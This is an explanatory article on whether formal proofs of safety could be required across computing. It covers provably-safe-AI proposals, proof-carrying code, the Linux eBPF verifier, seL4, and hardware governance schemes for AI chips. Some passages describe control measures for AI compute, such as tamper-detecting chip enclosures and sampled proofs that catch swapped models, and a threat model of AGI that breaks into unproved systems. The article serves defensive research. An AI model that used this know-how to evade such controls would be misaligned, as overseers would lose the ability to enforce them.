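# Requiring formal proofs of safety: could the world's computing infrastructure be replaced to make it possible?

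## What would it mean to require proofs of safety?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system meets a stated requirement for every input and state that the model of the system covers. Engineers have used it for decades on chip designs and some critical software. For nearly everything else they rely on testing, which means running the program on chosen inputs and checking the output.

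Some AI safety researchers think that testing will not be enough once AI systems can attack software as well as the best human experts. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful computers should run only programs that carry a machine-checked proof of stated safety properties, on hardware that meets a similar standard. Almost no software or hardware in use today meets these standards, so adopting the rule in full would mean replacing most of the world's computing infrastructure, from the chips upward. Whether anyone could do that depends on engineering, money, agreement between governments, and what a proof of safety is, which is easiest to see with a very small program.

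### Reading the i-th item of a list

Programmers usually count from zero, so a list of three items has items 0, 1 and 2. If a program written in a language such as C tries to read item 3, it may get whatever is stored next in memory, which could be somebody's password. A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory it isn't allowed to access, and reading past the end of a list is a common violation.

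Verification starts from a specification, which is the requirement written in a formal language. For a function that reads one item, it could be:

*For every list xs and every whole number i, if 0 ≤ i < length(xs), then read(xs, i) returns the item at position i of xs.*

The implementation is the code that has to meet this. A simple version returns the first item if i is 0; otherwise it drops the first item and reads item i − 1 of what remains.

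A tester would try some lists and some values of i. On a modern machine i is typically a 64-bit number with about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so trying them all on just one list would take more than 580 years at a billion tests a second, and the number of possible lists is unlimited. Testers instead pick awkward cases, such as the empty list, the last item and one past the end. They often find the bug this way, but they can miss it if they don't think of the right case. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug in Amazon's database DynamoDB that got through extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing. The paper also notes that tests are themselves software and can have bugs.

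The proof covers every case in two steps. If i is 0, the condition i < length(xs) guarantees at least one item, and the code correctly returns the first. Now suppose i is greater than 0, and that the code works for i − 1 on every list long enough. Dropping the first item leaves a list one shorter, so i − 1 is still a valid position in it, and the code returns the item there, which is the item at position i of the original list. The claim holds for 0, and it holds for each number if it holds for the one before, so it holds for all of them.

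A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, is software for writing such arguments in a form that a machine can check. A proof checker is a small program that accepts or rejects a finished proof, whoever or whatever wrote it.

The Lean project's textbook, *Functional Programming in Lean*, works through nearly the same case. A program that reads item 3 from a list of three animals does not compile, because Lean cannot prove that 3 is less than the length of the list. Lean also rejects a function that returns the third entry of an unknown list, until the programmer adds a second argument, which is evidence that the list has more than two entries. Every caller must then supply that evidence, so the running program needs no check. A programmer who cannot supply the evidence can use a checked version, which returns either an "absent" result or an error that halts the program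 partway through its work. These versions also keep the program inside its own memory.

### What the proof takes for granted

The two-step argument assumes that numbers in a computer behave like numbers in mathematics, but they may not. Bernardi and colleagues write the factorial function in OCaml and Haskell, with code that differs only in minor syntax. For the factorial of 30, the Haskell program returns the correct 33-digit number, but the OCaml program returns 458793068007522304 because OCaml's ordinary integers have a fixed width and the calculation overflows without warning. A proof that assumes whole numbers of unlimited size would therefore hold for the Haskell program but not for the OCaml one.

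The trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to be worth anything: the specification, the model of the machine, the checker and the hardware. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verify parts of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, and list their trusted base unusually frankly. They trust the compiler for the programming language Rust, two tools that translate Rust into Lean, their own transcription of processor instructions from the manufacturers' manuals, Lean's checker, the hardware, and their formal version of each cryptographic standard, which people had to review by hand. They do not have to trust the proofs, because Lean checks every step, so they could leave most of the proving to AI agents. Their theorems do not cover secrets leaking through side channels such as timing,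 and SymCrypt relies on separate tests for those leaks.

A mistake in the specification is harder to notice than a mistake in a proof, because no checker rejects it. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example involving a function that reads from a stream of data. A machine-checked proof established that the program never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes. The proof was correct, but the specification covered only one pattern of use, in which the program opens the stream, reads once and closes it. If a program instead reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, which the library's rules allow, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end, because the code compares the request with the total size of the stream instead of with what remains.

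### The proposal

Tegmark, a physicist, and Omohundro, an AI researcher, argue from the fact that no system can prove a falsehood, however intelligent it is. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas, to break into computer systems at least as well as the best human hackers. But a proof checker can be tiny. They cite one for a system called Metamath that has about 300 lines of Python. Under their rule, an AI may write the code and the proof but not the checker.

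The proposal relies mainly on proof-carrying code, software delivered with a proof that the receiving machine checks before running it. George Necula introduced the idea in the 1990s, and researchers have since built checkers for narrow uses. *Keel* (2026) puts one, with its own correctness proof, inside the Linux kernel. The proposal also includes "provably compliant hardware", physical devices that check compliance with a formal specification before they act. For example, a lock would open only to the right key, and a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip on which most AI runs, could run only proof-carrying code. A global industry standard would extend the rule to powerful hardware and operating systems generally, with stricter specifications as the risk grows.

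They illustrate this with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus by drone. In the world they propose, the group would have to defeat four separate safeguards. The design software would not produce a pathogen, the data centre's GPUs would not run uncertified programs, the DNA synthesiser would not start without a proof of safety, and the drone would not take off.

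Drug approval is their model for the law. A company has to satisfy government-appointed experts before it may sell a medicine, and the developer of a potentially harmful AI would likewise have to show that it met standards society had agreed on. The hardware would enforce this automatically by refusing to run anything that had not been shown to meet them. The two cases are more alike in who has to prove safety than in what counts as proof. Drug regulators rely on statistical evidence from clinical trials, and they use judgement when the evidence is mixed. A chip that checks proofs can't weigh evidence in this way, so any judgement has to go into the specification beforehand.

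Tegmark and Omohundro propose requiring proofs in stages, starting with nuclear weapons and high-hazard biological laboratories, then moving to the GPUs that run advanced AI, together with the factories that make them and their supply chains. They note that control of the chip sector could also limit how fast frontier AI advances.

Most of today's AI would not meet the requirement. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful proved programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings seem too messy to verify. In their plan, neural networks would discover algorithms, and AI tools would then turn these into ordinary code with proofs. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) reports progress on the second step, with AI systems writing verified code at success rates of 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The first step is a problem because a network in training is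 itself an unproved program running on GPUs. GPUs that ran only proved code could not train the next network unless the training software came with a proof that it would contain whatever emerged, and nobody has shown how to write such a proof.

Critics also doubt the premise. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that a proof only moves the problem into the specification and the model of the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* urges extreme scepticism about obtaining strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

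### Can an adversary break anything that lacks a proof?

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI, and they base this claim on Gödel's completeness theorem. The theorem states that whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A model is any mathematical structure in which the axioms hold. From this theorem and the fact that computers have finitely many states, they reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way.

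The conclusion is right for one fully described machine of fixed size, but for a simpler reason than Gödel's theorem. If none of the states the machine can reach is bad, a complete list of those states is a proof of safety. The theorem does not help with claims about finite systems of every size. Boris Trakhtenbrot showed in 1950 that no system of checkable proofs can prove every statement that is true in all finite structures and no others.

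A proof that checks every possible state of a device separately would be too long to write out. Even a device with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or roughly 10²⁴⁶⁶. Often there is a shortcut, as there was for the list-reading function, but there is no known guarantee that one always exists, and most specialists in the field believe that sometimes there is none. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) studies statements of the form "no contradiction of length n follows from the axioms of theory T". If T is consistent, each such statement is true and concerns only finitely many possible proofs. T itself can prove these statements with proofs whose length grows only as a polynomial in n. Pudlák thinks it very plausible that a sufficiently weaker theory has no proofs that short. Proving this conjecture would be extremely hard, because it would also prove that P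 ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science.

"Has no proof" can mean that no proof exists, that no proof of feasible length exists, or that nobody has found one. The argument holds only under the first meaning. A legal requirement would use the third, so it would bar some safe programs.

The existence of a violation also doesn't guarantee that an adversary will find it. Tegmark and Omohundro want their hardware to check digital signatures, for example. In the usual signature schemes, some string of bits is always a valid forgery, and an attacker could in principle guess it. The schemes are useful because the search appears to be hopelessly long, but nobody has proved that it is, and their security proofs depend on that assumption. If any violation that exists must be treated as one an adversary will find, the proposed safeguards would themselves be open to attack.

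Tegmark and Omohundro have a better argument that doesn't rely on Gödel's theorems. They grant that infrastructure could be safe without anyone holding the proofs, but people would then have to make decisions based on beliefs and evidence. A capable adversary can manipulate beliefs and fabricate evidence, whereas a proof that anyone can check with a small program is much harder to fake. This is a good reason to want proofs wherever a mistake would be catastrophic and someone can write down the property to be proved, but it doesn't show that every system without a proof is unsafe.

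### How wide a requirement?

A government could require proofs at very different scales. A component mandate would require them for a short list of small, widely used parts, such as cryptographic libraries. One entry on the list might resemble the SymCrypt work, which involved 16,700 lines of Rust, 237,000 lines of Lean, and a specification drawn from public standards. Inspectors could check the proofs once, before release, and the computers that use the library would not have to change.

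A critical-infrastructure mandate would require proofs for systems such as power grids, hospitals and AI data centres. The weapons and laboratories at the top of Tegmark and Omohundro's list belong at this level too. Britain already classes its data infrastructure, including data centres, as critical national infrastructure, so the legal category exists. Deciding which systems it should include is hard. In 2021 a fault in routing software at the telecoms company Orange cut off France's emergency numbers for seven hours, and Bernardi and colleagues indirectly attribute five deaths to the outage. A rule confined to software inside hospitals would not have covered the routing software.

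A universal mandate would require all sufficiently powerful hardware to run only software with a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro ultimately want this, though they set no threshold for "sufficiently powerful". Such a mandate would need new chips and operating systems as well as new programs, because the machine itself has to block unproved code.

They give no estimate of what that would cost. They put the world's annual output at $105 trillion and ask how much human survival is worth: "$1 trillion? $50 trillion?" The lower figure is about 1% of that output, and the higher one is nearly half.

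## How would a computer refuse to run unproved code?

A universal mandate needs computers that can distinguish proved programs from unproved ones without trusting whoever wrote them. George Necula and Peter Lee built a small system of this kind at Carnegie Mellon University in 1996. They wanted to let applications add their own code to an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the machine. Code runs fast there, but one bad addition can crash the computer or expose everything stored on it.

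### Proof-carrying code, step by step

In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) start with a safety policy published by the host, the machine that will run the code. The policy specifies which memory a program may read and write, what the host guarantees when it starts the program, and which rules of logic a proof may use. In their example, the kernel keeps a table in which each user's entry has a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both words of its own entry, but may change the data word only if the tag is not zero.

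The producer then writes a program and attaches a proof that the program obeys the policy. In this case, the program is seven machine instructions that add 1 to the data word if the tag allows it.

When the package arrives, the host works backwards through the machine code from the last instruction to determine what the proof must establish. Every read adds the condition that the program may read that address, every write adds the condition that it may write there, and every branch puts an "if" in front of the conditions from the instructions after it. For the seven instructions, the proof must show that the program may read the data word, may read the tag and, if the tag is not zero, may write the data word. The policy allows all of this. If the programmer had forgotten to test the tag, the last condition would have no "if", and the producer could not prove it, because the policy forbids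 writing when the tag is zero.

Even this proof needs some care with arithmetic. The program finds the tag by adding 8 to an address and then subtracting 8. On a 64-bit machine, this is sure to give back the original number only if that number fits in 64 bits to begin with, so the policy has to guarantee that it does.

Finally, a small checker tests the attached proof against the conditions that the host derived. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C and accepted this proof in 1.4 milliseconds. If somebody tampers with the code in transit, the conditions will usually change and the proof will no longer fit them. If somebody changes both the code and the proof and the proof still passes, the new program also obeys the policy.

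An accepted program needs no further checks while it runs. Necula and Lee tested this on four packet filters, which are short programs that decide whether to pass a piece of network traffic to an application. Their filters ran about ten times faster than those in the standard system of the time, which interpreted and checked each instruction as it ran. After 1,200 packets, or about a second of traffic on their network, one filter had saved as much time as its proof took to check.

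Their filters had no loops. For a program with loops, the prover needs an invariant for each loop, meaning a statement that stays true on every pass. Their tools could not find invariants automatically, so they wrote them by hand for a routine of 39 instructions. For programs that are hard to prove safe, they could also add run-time checks. A program that tests an address before using it is much easier to prove safe, though it runs more slowly.

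### The Linux eBPF verifier

Necula and Lee compared their system with the BSD Packet Filter. Its descendant, eBPF, now lets people add programs to the Linux kernel for networking, monitoring and security. A part of the kernel called the verifier analyses each program before admitting it, so the program doesn't have to come with a proof.

The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page describes the method. The verifier simulates the program along every path it could take, and keeps track of what kind of value each register (a storage slot in the processor) holds and what range the value could lie in. Suppose a program needs bytes 12 and 13 of a network packet, which show what type of packet it is:

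    start = address of the packet's first byte
    end   = address just after its last byte
    type  = the two bytes at start + 12

The verifier rejects this with the error "invalid access to packet". The packet might be only 10 bytes long, and the program would then read past its end. One more line fixes it:

    start = address of the packet's first byte
    end   = address just after its last byte
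    if start + 14 > end, stop
    type  = the two bytes at start + 12

The program now reaches the last line only if the packet has at least 14 bytes. The verifier records that the first 14 are safe to read, and it accepts the program because bytes 12 and 13 are among them. If the programmer had written 13 instead of 14, the verifier would still refuse the program, because bytes are numbered from zero and byte 13 is the fourteenth.

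This analysis also rejects some safe programs. In an example from *Keel*, a program writes two records into an 800-byte space. The first record takes up n bytes, and the second starts at position n and takes at most 800 − n, so they always fit. But the verifier tracks the second record's position and length separately. It calculates that the record starts at position 800 or earlier and is at most 800 bytes long, concludes that the write might reach byte 1,600, and rejects the program. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rax* (2025) treats such rejections as a significant problem for developers, whose code can be safe by the rules of the language they wrote it in and still be rejected.

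Hao Sun's 2025 proposal to the kernel's developers, *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*, would solve this with a limited form of proof-carrying code. When the verifier cannot establish a condition, it sends that condition to a solver outside the kernel. The solver sends back a proof, which the kernel checks before continuing. For the program with the two records, the proof has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. With this addition, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs it previously rejected. The solver has more than 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel has to trust only the checker, which has about 5,000.

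The Rutgers University team that wrote *Keel*, a proved replacement for those 5,000 lines, found 13 bugs in the original code. Some would have let someone use a forged proof to get an unsafe program into the kernel.

The replacement still depends on the verifier to work out what needs proving, and the verifier has many more bugs. In December 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a study in which its models looked for logic errors by trying to write informal proofs that code was correct. The models found more than 100 bugs in the eBPF verifier, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) calls a full proof of the verifier a huge undertaking, because the verifier has so many features and its code changes with every release. Researchers have proved parts of it correct. The kernel can also introduce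 an error after verification, when it translates the program into machine code. Necula and Lee avoided that problem by checking the machine code itself.

It may be easier to assume that the verifier is sometimes wrong and check programs as they run. *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* describes a system that stops a program if its values leave the ranges the verifier predicted. The checks slow programs down by 1.2% on average. I think it would be hard to find a better approach for memory safety, but this one works only for properties that a machine can test at the moment they are violated.

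### What existing controls prove

Most computers already refuse to run some software, though for reasons other than a missing proof. With code signing, the developer attaches a digital signature, which the computer uses to check that the code came from the holder of a certain key and that nobody has changed it since. Necula and Lee point out that a developer can sign an unsafe program just as easily as a safe one.

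In secure boot, each stage of start-up checks the next stage's signature before handing over control, beginning when the power comes on. A computer that checked proofs would need something like it, or an attacker could start the machine with the checker removed. Secure boot can also have bugs, and Anthropic's study found one in Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip where this chain of checks begins. According to Help Net Security, the flaw could have let the chip run unverified firmware, and the maintainers have fixed it.

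Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere find out what software a machine is running. The machine sends a signed report containing a digital fingerprint of its software, which identifies the program but doesn't show how it behaves. *Attestable Audit* (2026) suggests having an auditing program, which outsiders can identify by attestation, examine the code and report only a fingerprint and its verdicts. The auditing program could check a formal proof in the same way. This would matter to AI companies, which want to keep their code secret, because Necula and Lee's scheme requires the host to have the code.

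WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in web browsers, is probably the nearest thing to a universal mandate in everyday use. Before running a WebAssembly program, the browser checks that each instruction receives the right types of value and that jumps go only to permitted places. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) describes a similar check on Java programs as a simple case of proof-carrying code, in which the proof is reduced to a set of type labels. Programmers hardly notice the requirement because their compilers meet it for them. But validation and run-time memory checks together only keep a program inside its own area of memory. The program can still corrupt its own data or misuse any permission the browser gives it.

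### Putting the check in AI chips

In all these systems, the host's owner wants the check to work. A legal mandate also has to work on owners who don't want the check, and they can replace an operating system that performs it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want the GPU itself to refuse unproved code.

The most detailed proposal for hardware like this is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who goes by Davidad, sets out its requirements in a talk (Davidad, in *flexHEG*). A secure processor, either beside the main AI chip or on the same piece of silicon, would hold a set of rules and block any computation it had not approved under them. An enclosure around both would have sensors to detect attempts to cut, heat or probe it, and would generate noise to hide any leaking signals. If the sensors detected tampering, the device would destroy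 the keys to its memory and become useless. Encrypted links between chips would let the rules cover a computation spread across a cluster.

The device would also protect its owner. It must never help an authority spy on the owner, and it may block computations only under rules the authority has disclosed. It must also work without sending any data out. The rules could change as often as every 10 minutes so that governments could respond to an emergency. A later section discusses the political question of who would write them.

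A rule could require a formal proof, but most of Davidad's examples require something weaker, such as passing safety tests before anyone can extract a newly trained model. FlexHEG is therefore more general than proof-carrying code, and could be useful even if nobody proves anything about a neural network.

It remains a design, and no AI chip on the market is known to work this way. Davidad calls it a set of requirements and says that some of the problems it breaks down into are unsolved. He thinks software without exploitable bugs is clearly possible, but he is less sure that anyone can secure hardware against someone with physical access to it. The secure processor must also be free of design errors, which the section on chips covers.

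In 2026, researchers have put more effort into verification methods that need no new chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes attaching recording devices to a data centre's network cables and using isolated computers to check random samples of the recorded work. It tentatively suggests an alternative, a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation took place as claimed while keeping the secret inputs hidden.

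Anthropic released a prototype of that kind, FlashProve, in November 2026. The owner of an AI model publishes a fingerprint of its weights, the numbers set by training. Every reply then comes with a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it. One possible use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), is to help regulators who allow only approved models. The proof does not show that the model or the reply is safe. For now, FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. It covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and makes no random choices, unlike most commercial services.

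### What the checks cost to run

A computer checks a proof about code once, when it loads the program. A cryptographic proof of execution covers only a single run, so the computation it requires must be repeated for each new run.

| System | Size of proof | Time to check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necula and Lee, four packet filters | 385 to 1,024 bytes, including the program | 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds | once per load |
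| Sun, proofs for eBPF | 168 bytes to 8.4 MB | up to about 3 seconds | once per load |
| *Keel*, proofs for eBPF | mostly small; the largest 1.4% have a median of 5.4 KB | about 13 microseconds for most; a median of 55 for the largest 1.4% | once per load |
| FlashProve | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 to 21 seconds | every request |

The overhead in the first three rows is small enough to ignore on almost any computer. But those measurements come from short programs and simple properties, mostly about staying inside a block of memory. Necula and Lee warn that proofs can in principle grow exponentially with program length, and proofs of richer properties for millions of lines of code might be far larger. Nobody has tried proof checking at the scale of a whole computer.

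With FlashProve, producing a proof takes much more computation than checking it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that on one H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as just running the model, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. A company that proved every reply would need around 70 GPUs making proofs for each GPU running the model.

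That rules out proving every reply, but an inspector may not need that. If a provider had to commit to all its replies and then prove a random 1% of them, it would use about 70% more GPU time. Proving one in a thousand would add 7%, and a provider that regularly swapped in an unapproved model would still be caught before long. Proving times are also falling quickly. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae, while FlashProve takes about nine seconds.

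### Updates, scripts, home-made programs and old machines

Under a mandate, every software update would need a new proof, even an urgent fix for a security hole, though the producer would not always have to start again. *Some Issues on Incremental Abstraction-Carrying Code* considers how a host that has already accepted a program could check only the parts that an update affects. A change in the policy is more disruptive, because existing programs may have no proof that they meet the new rules. A FlexHEG device that received new rules every 10 minutes could stop a lot of software at once. Developers who presented a plan for eBPF safety certificates at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) listed changing policies and certificate size among the issues to discuss.

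Scripts are harder. To the machine, a script in Python or JavaScript is data that another program, the interpreter, reads and carries out. A proof that the interpreter is memory-safe covers every script it runs, but doesn't stop a script from deleting files or sending them to a stranger. To prevent this, a policy must either require a proof for each script, including the thousands that AI agents write, or limit what the interpreter lets any script do. Neural networks raise the same difficulty. The weights are data to the program that multiplies them, so a GPU could run a fully proved program and still be running a dangerous model.

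The burden on people who write their own programs depends on the policy. If it requires only memory safety, a compiler could insert run-time checks and produce the proof automatically, and a hobbyist might never see it. If it requires more, even a student's first program would need a specification and a proof, unless the law exempted small programs, and attackers would try to use that exemption too.

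Owners of existing computers could install a proof checker as part of a new operating system, but the hardware would not stop them from removing it. Network recorders could monitor AI chips already installed in large data centres, where inspectors know what to look for and where. For the laptops, phones and servers already in use, regulators could only ask owners to cooperate or wait for the machines to wear out.

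## What would have to change in operating systems?

A proof checker is only useful if an attacker can't switch it off. On most computers that depends on the kernel, which has unrestricted access to the hardware. An attacker who takes over the kernel can skip the check, or change a program in memory after it passes. A proof about an application therefore guarantees little if the kernel has an exploitable flaw.

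In October 2026 the security researcher Paulos Yibelo disclosed a Linux flaw that defeated one of the main protections in cloud computing. Cloud companies run customers' software in virtual machines, simulated computers meant to isolate customers from each other and from the real machine. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes how Yibelo broke out of a virtual machine and took full control of the real one. The demonstration left out a layer of protection that operators normally add, and Amazon said the flaw did not affect its own cloud services. The bug was in Linux's networking code, so a proof that the virtual-machine software was correct would not have helped.

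Linux has many flaws that attackers could use to take over a machine. For about $1.21 million, OpenAI's agents found 948 that would let a program gain extra privileges, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*.

### How the seL4 proof works

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe what they believe was the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel meets its specification. They made this possible by keeping the kernel very small. seL4 is a microkernel, which does only the jobs that need full privileges, such as switching between programs and passing messages. File systems, networking and nearly all device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. This leaves about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code in the kernel.

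The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification gives the effect of every request a program can make. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures, and the C code is what people compile and run.

The scheduler decides which thread (a running strand of a program) runs next. The abstract specification allows it to pick any ready thread or to idle. In the executable specification, it goes through the priority levels from highest to lowest and takes the first ready thread it finds. The C code does the same thing with pointers and tightly packed data.

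The proof shows that every step the C code can take matches one that the executable specification allows, and that every step of the executable specification matches one that the abstract specification allows. The C code can therefore do only what the abstract specification allows, a property known as functional correctness. The scheduler meets this requirement because taking the highest-priority ready thread is one of the choices the abstract specification permits. If the code could ever pick a thread that was still waiting for a message, that step would match nothing in the abstract specification, and the proof would fail.

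Student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another processor had turned up 16 defects in the C code, and the proof turned up another 144. In one case, the hardware returned 255 to mean "no interrupt", but one line of the kernel compared it with zero.

A compiler can introduce errors when it translates C code into machine code. For some processors, a separate tool proves that the machine code behaves as the C proof assumes.

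The specification could still be flawed, so the team also proved that it enforces integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that a program can't change data without permission, whatever it does. For example, a camera program that is only allowed to send messages to a navigation program can't alter the route stored in that program's memory. Confidentiality means that a program can't learn another program's data without permission.

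### What the proof took, and what it leaves out

The proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle, for a kernel that took 2.2 person-years to design and write. About 9 of those 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years.

The effort needed to prove later changes varies widely. A new request that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a person-week to prove. A new way of replying to messages changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke properties that other parts of the kernel relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. The proofs are now well over a million lines long (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*).

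seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what people still have to trust. It includes about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, 1,200 lines of start-up code, the management of the processor's caches (small, fast copies of memory), and the hardware itself. The confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing.

Bugs have turned up in these gaps. In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix for a bug that could crash even verified versions on 32-bit Arm processors. A program with enough permissions could make the kernel perform a cache operation on memory that was no longer mapped, and the kernel crashed because it didn't check for this. The proof rules out crashes only if cache operations are safe, and nobody had proved that they were. A later release fixed more flaws in code outside the proofs, several of them reported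 by Anthropic, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. If the proofs are sound, one would expect the remaining bugs to be in the parts they don't cover.

The proofs also vary by processor. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists four processor families, and the Foundation has since announced the last security proof for 64-bit Arm. *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created the kernel, names the two families for which the proof covers the machine code.

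| Processor family | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Armv7) | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm | yes | yes | no |
| x86-64 (most PCs and servers) | yes | no | no |

Each "yes" applies to particular settings on particular chips. All the proofs assume that the kernel runs on a single processor core, although work on proofs for several cores is under way. 64-bit Arm is the only architecture on which the security proofs cover a version that can host virtual machines.

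### Why Linux is harder than its size suggests

Linux 7.2 has more than 43 million lines (Linux Pro Magazine, *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2*, 2026), about 5,000 times as many as seL4. This count includes every line of every file, including documentation, according to OSTechNix. More than half of the code is device drivers (Leemhuis, *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*). No single computer uses all of the kernel's code. For example, code for specific processor types takes up about 4.5 million lines, but a typical PC needs less than half a million of them (Tom's Hardware, *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines*).

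Even a much smaller Linux would be very hard to verify, because the effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long takes about a hundred times the work. Heiser points out that dividing the larger system into ten equal modules, each verified separately, would limit the increase to tenfold, but calls this highly optimistic because the modules' specifications would add up to more than the original.

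Linux is difficult to divide in this way because its parts share memory. Most of its drivers run inside the kernel, where a mistake in one can damage data belonging to any other part. If the scheduler keeps its threads in a linked list, a prover that relies on the list has to show that nothing else in the kernel, including a printer driver, ever corrupts it. Yibelo's attack exploited this kind of sharing. According to iTnews, one part of Linux overwrote a packet's header after another part had read and trusted it.

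Concurrency, where several things happen at once, makes this worse. If two cores add an entry to the same list at the same moment, both may attach their entries to the same place, and one is lost. A proof has to rule this out for every order in which the steps could happen, and two cores taking ten steps each can interleave them in 184,756 ways. The seL4 team avoided most of the problem by using one core and letting the kernel respond to interrupts only at a few chosen points.

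In 2016, Ronghui Gu, Zhong Shao and colleagues published CertiKOS, a verified framework for concurrent kernels. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, lists it among the field's breakthroughs. Concurrency therefore doesn't make verification impossible, but a kernel designed for verification is much easier to verify than Linux, whose developers had other priorities.

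Drivers are a further problem because a proof about a driver needs a precise model of the device it controls. If the manufacturer doesn't publish how the device behaves, the model is partly guesswork. Manufacturers can also stop publishing information that a proof depends on. The seL4 team once had a proven limit on how long each kernel operation could take on Arm chips, but it went out of date after Arm stopped publishing the timing of its instructions. The team has since redone the analysis for RISC-V processors with open designs.

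Researchers have started to formally verify drivers. *OpenBSD formal driver verification with SeL4* (2023) applies seL4's methods to a driver from another operating system, OpenBSD, for a device that produces random numbers. Most drivers are far more complicated.

### Starting again with small systems

One option is to replace Linux with a new system built from parts small enough to prove correct. LionsOS, which Heiser's group at UNSW Sydney is developing on seL4, takes this approach. Each driver and service is a separate program, and seL4 stops it from interfering with the others. Most components in one example system have fewer than 500 lines of code.

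A second-year student wrote the LionsOS driver for one Ethernet controller in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same hardware. Because the modules are small and separate, automated tools may be able to prove much of the system correct. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), the project's design paper, gives the cost of the original seL4 proof as about $350 per line and describes this as too high for a whole operating system. Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to be complete in 2027.

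LionsOS is simple partly because it does less than Linux. Its designers intend it for devices with a fixed purpose, such as a payment terminal, and decide in advance which programs will run and what each may access. A laptop owner who installs new programs every week needs a more flexible system. seL4 already runs in some electric cars made by NIO and in military systems, but Heiser says that most of the successful seL4 projects needed help from its creators or several UNSW graduates on staff.

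Someone would also have to write new drivers for every device. Heiser considers that impractical, so LionsOS can run an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine. The payment terminal runs its graphics driver this way.

### Keeping old software in compartments

The other approach is to keep the old software despite its bugs and try to stop their effects from spreading. A verified kernel runs underneath, and each piece of old software gets its own virtual machine with only the connections it needs.

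The best evidence for this comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its largest test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. A flight computer operates the controls, and a mission computer communicates with the ground and manages the camera. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the programme's professional hackers broke into the original software within an hour. They could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked.

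Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer in stages. They first moved the existing system, including Linux, into one virtual machine on seL4. This step alone added no security. Next they split the system into several compartments with narrow channels between them. Finally, they rewrote the most sensitive parts, such as encryption and the link to the ground station, as small programs that run directly on seL4. The camera software stayed on Linux in its own virtual machine.

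For the final test, the attackers had all the source code and documentation. They also had full control of the camera's virtual machine, as if they had already hacked it. According to DARPA (2025), the team tried two attacks in flight, with two test pilots aboard. In one, the team used hostile camera software to try to change the helicopter's route. In the other, it used a virus on a USB device to try to infect the rest of the mission computer through the data-logging software. The attacks compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the helicopter. In their own assessments, the hackers found no exploitable flaws in the rebuilt software.

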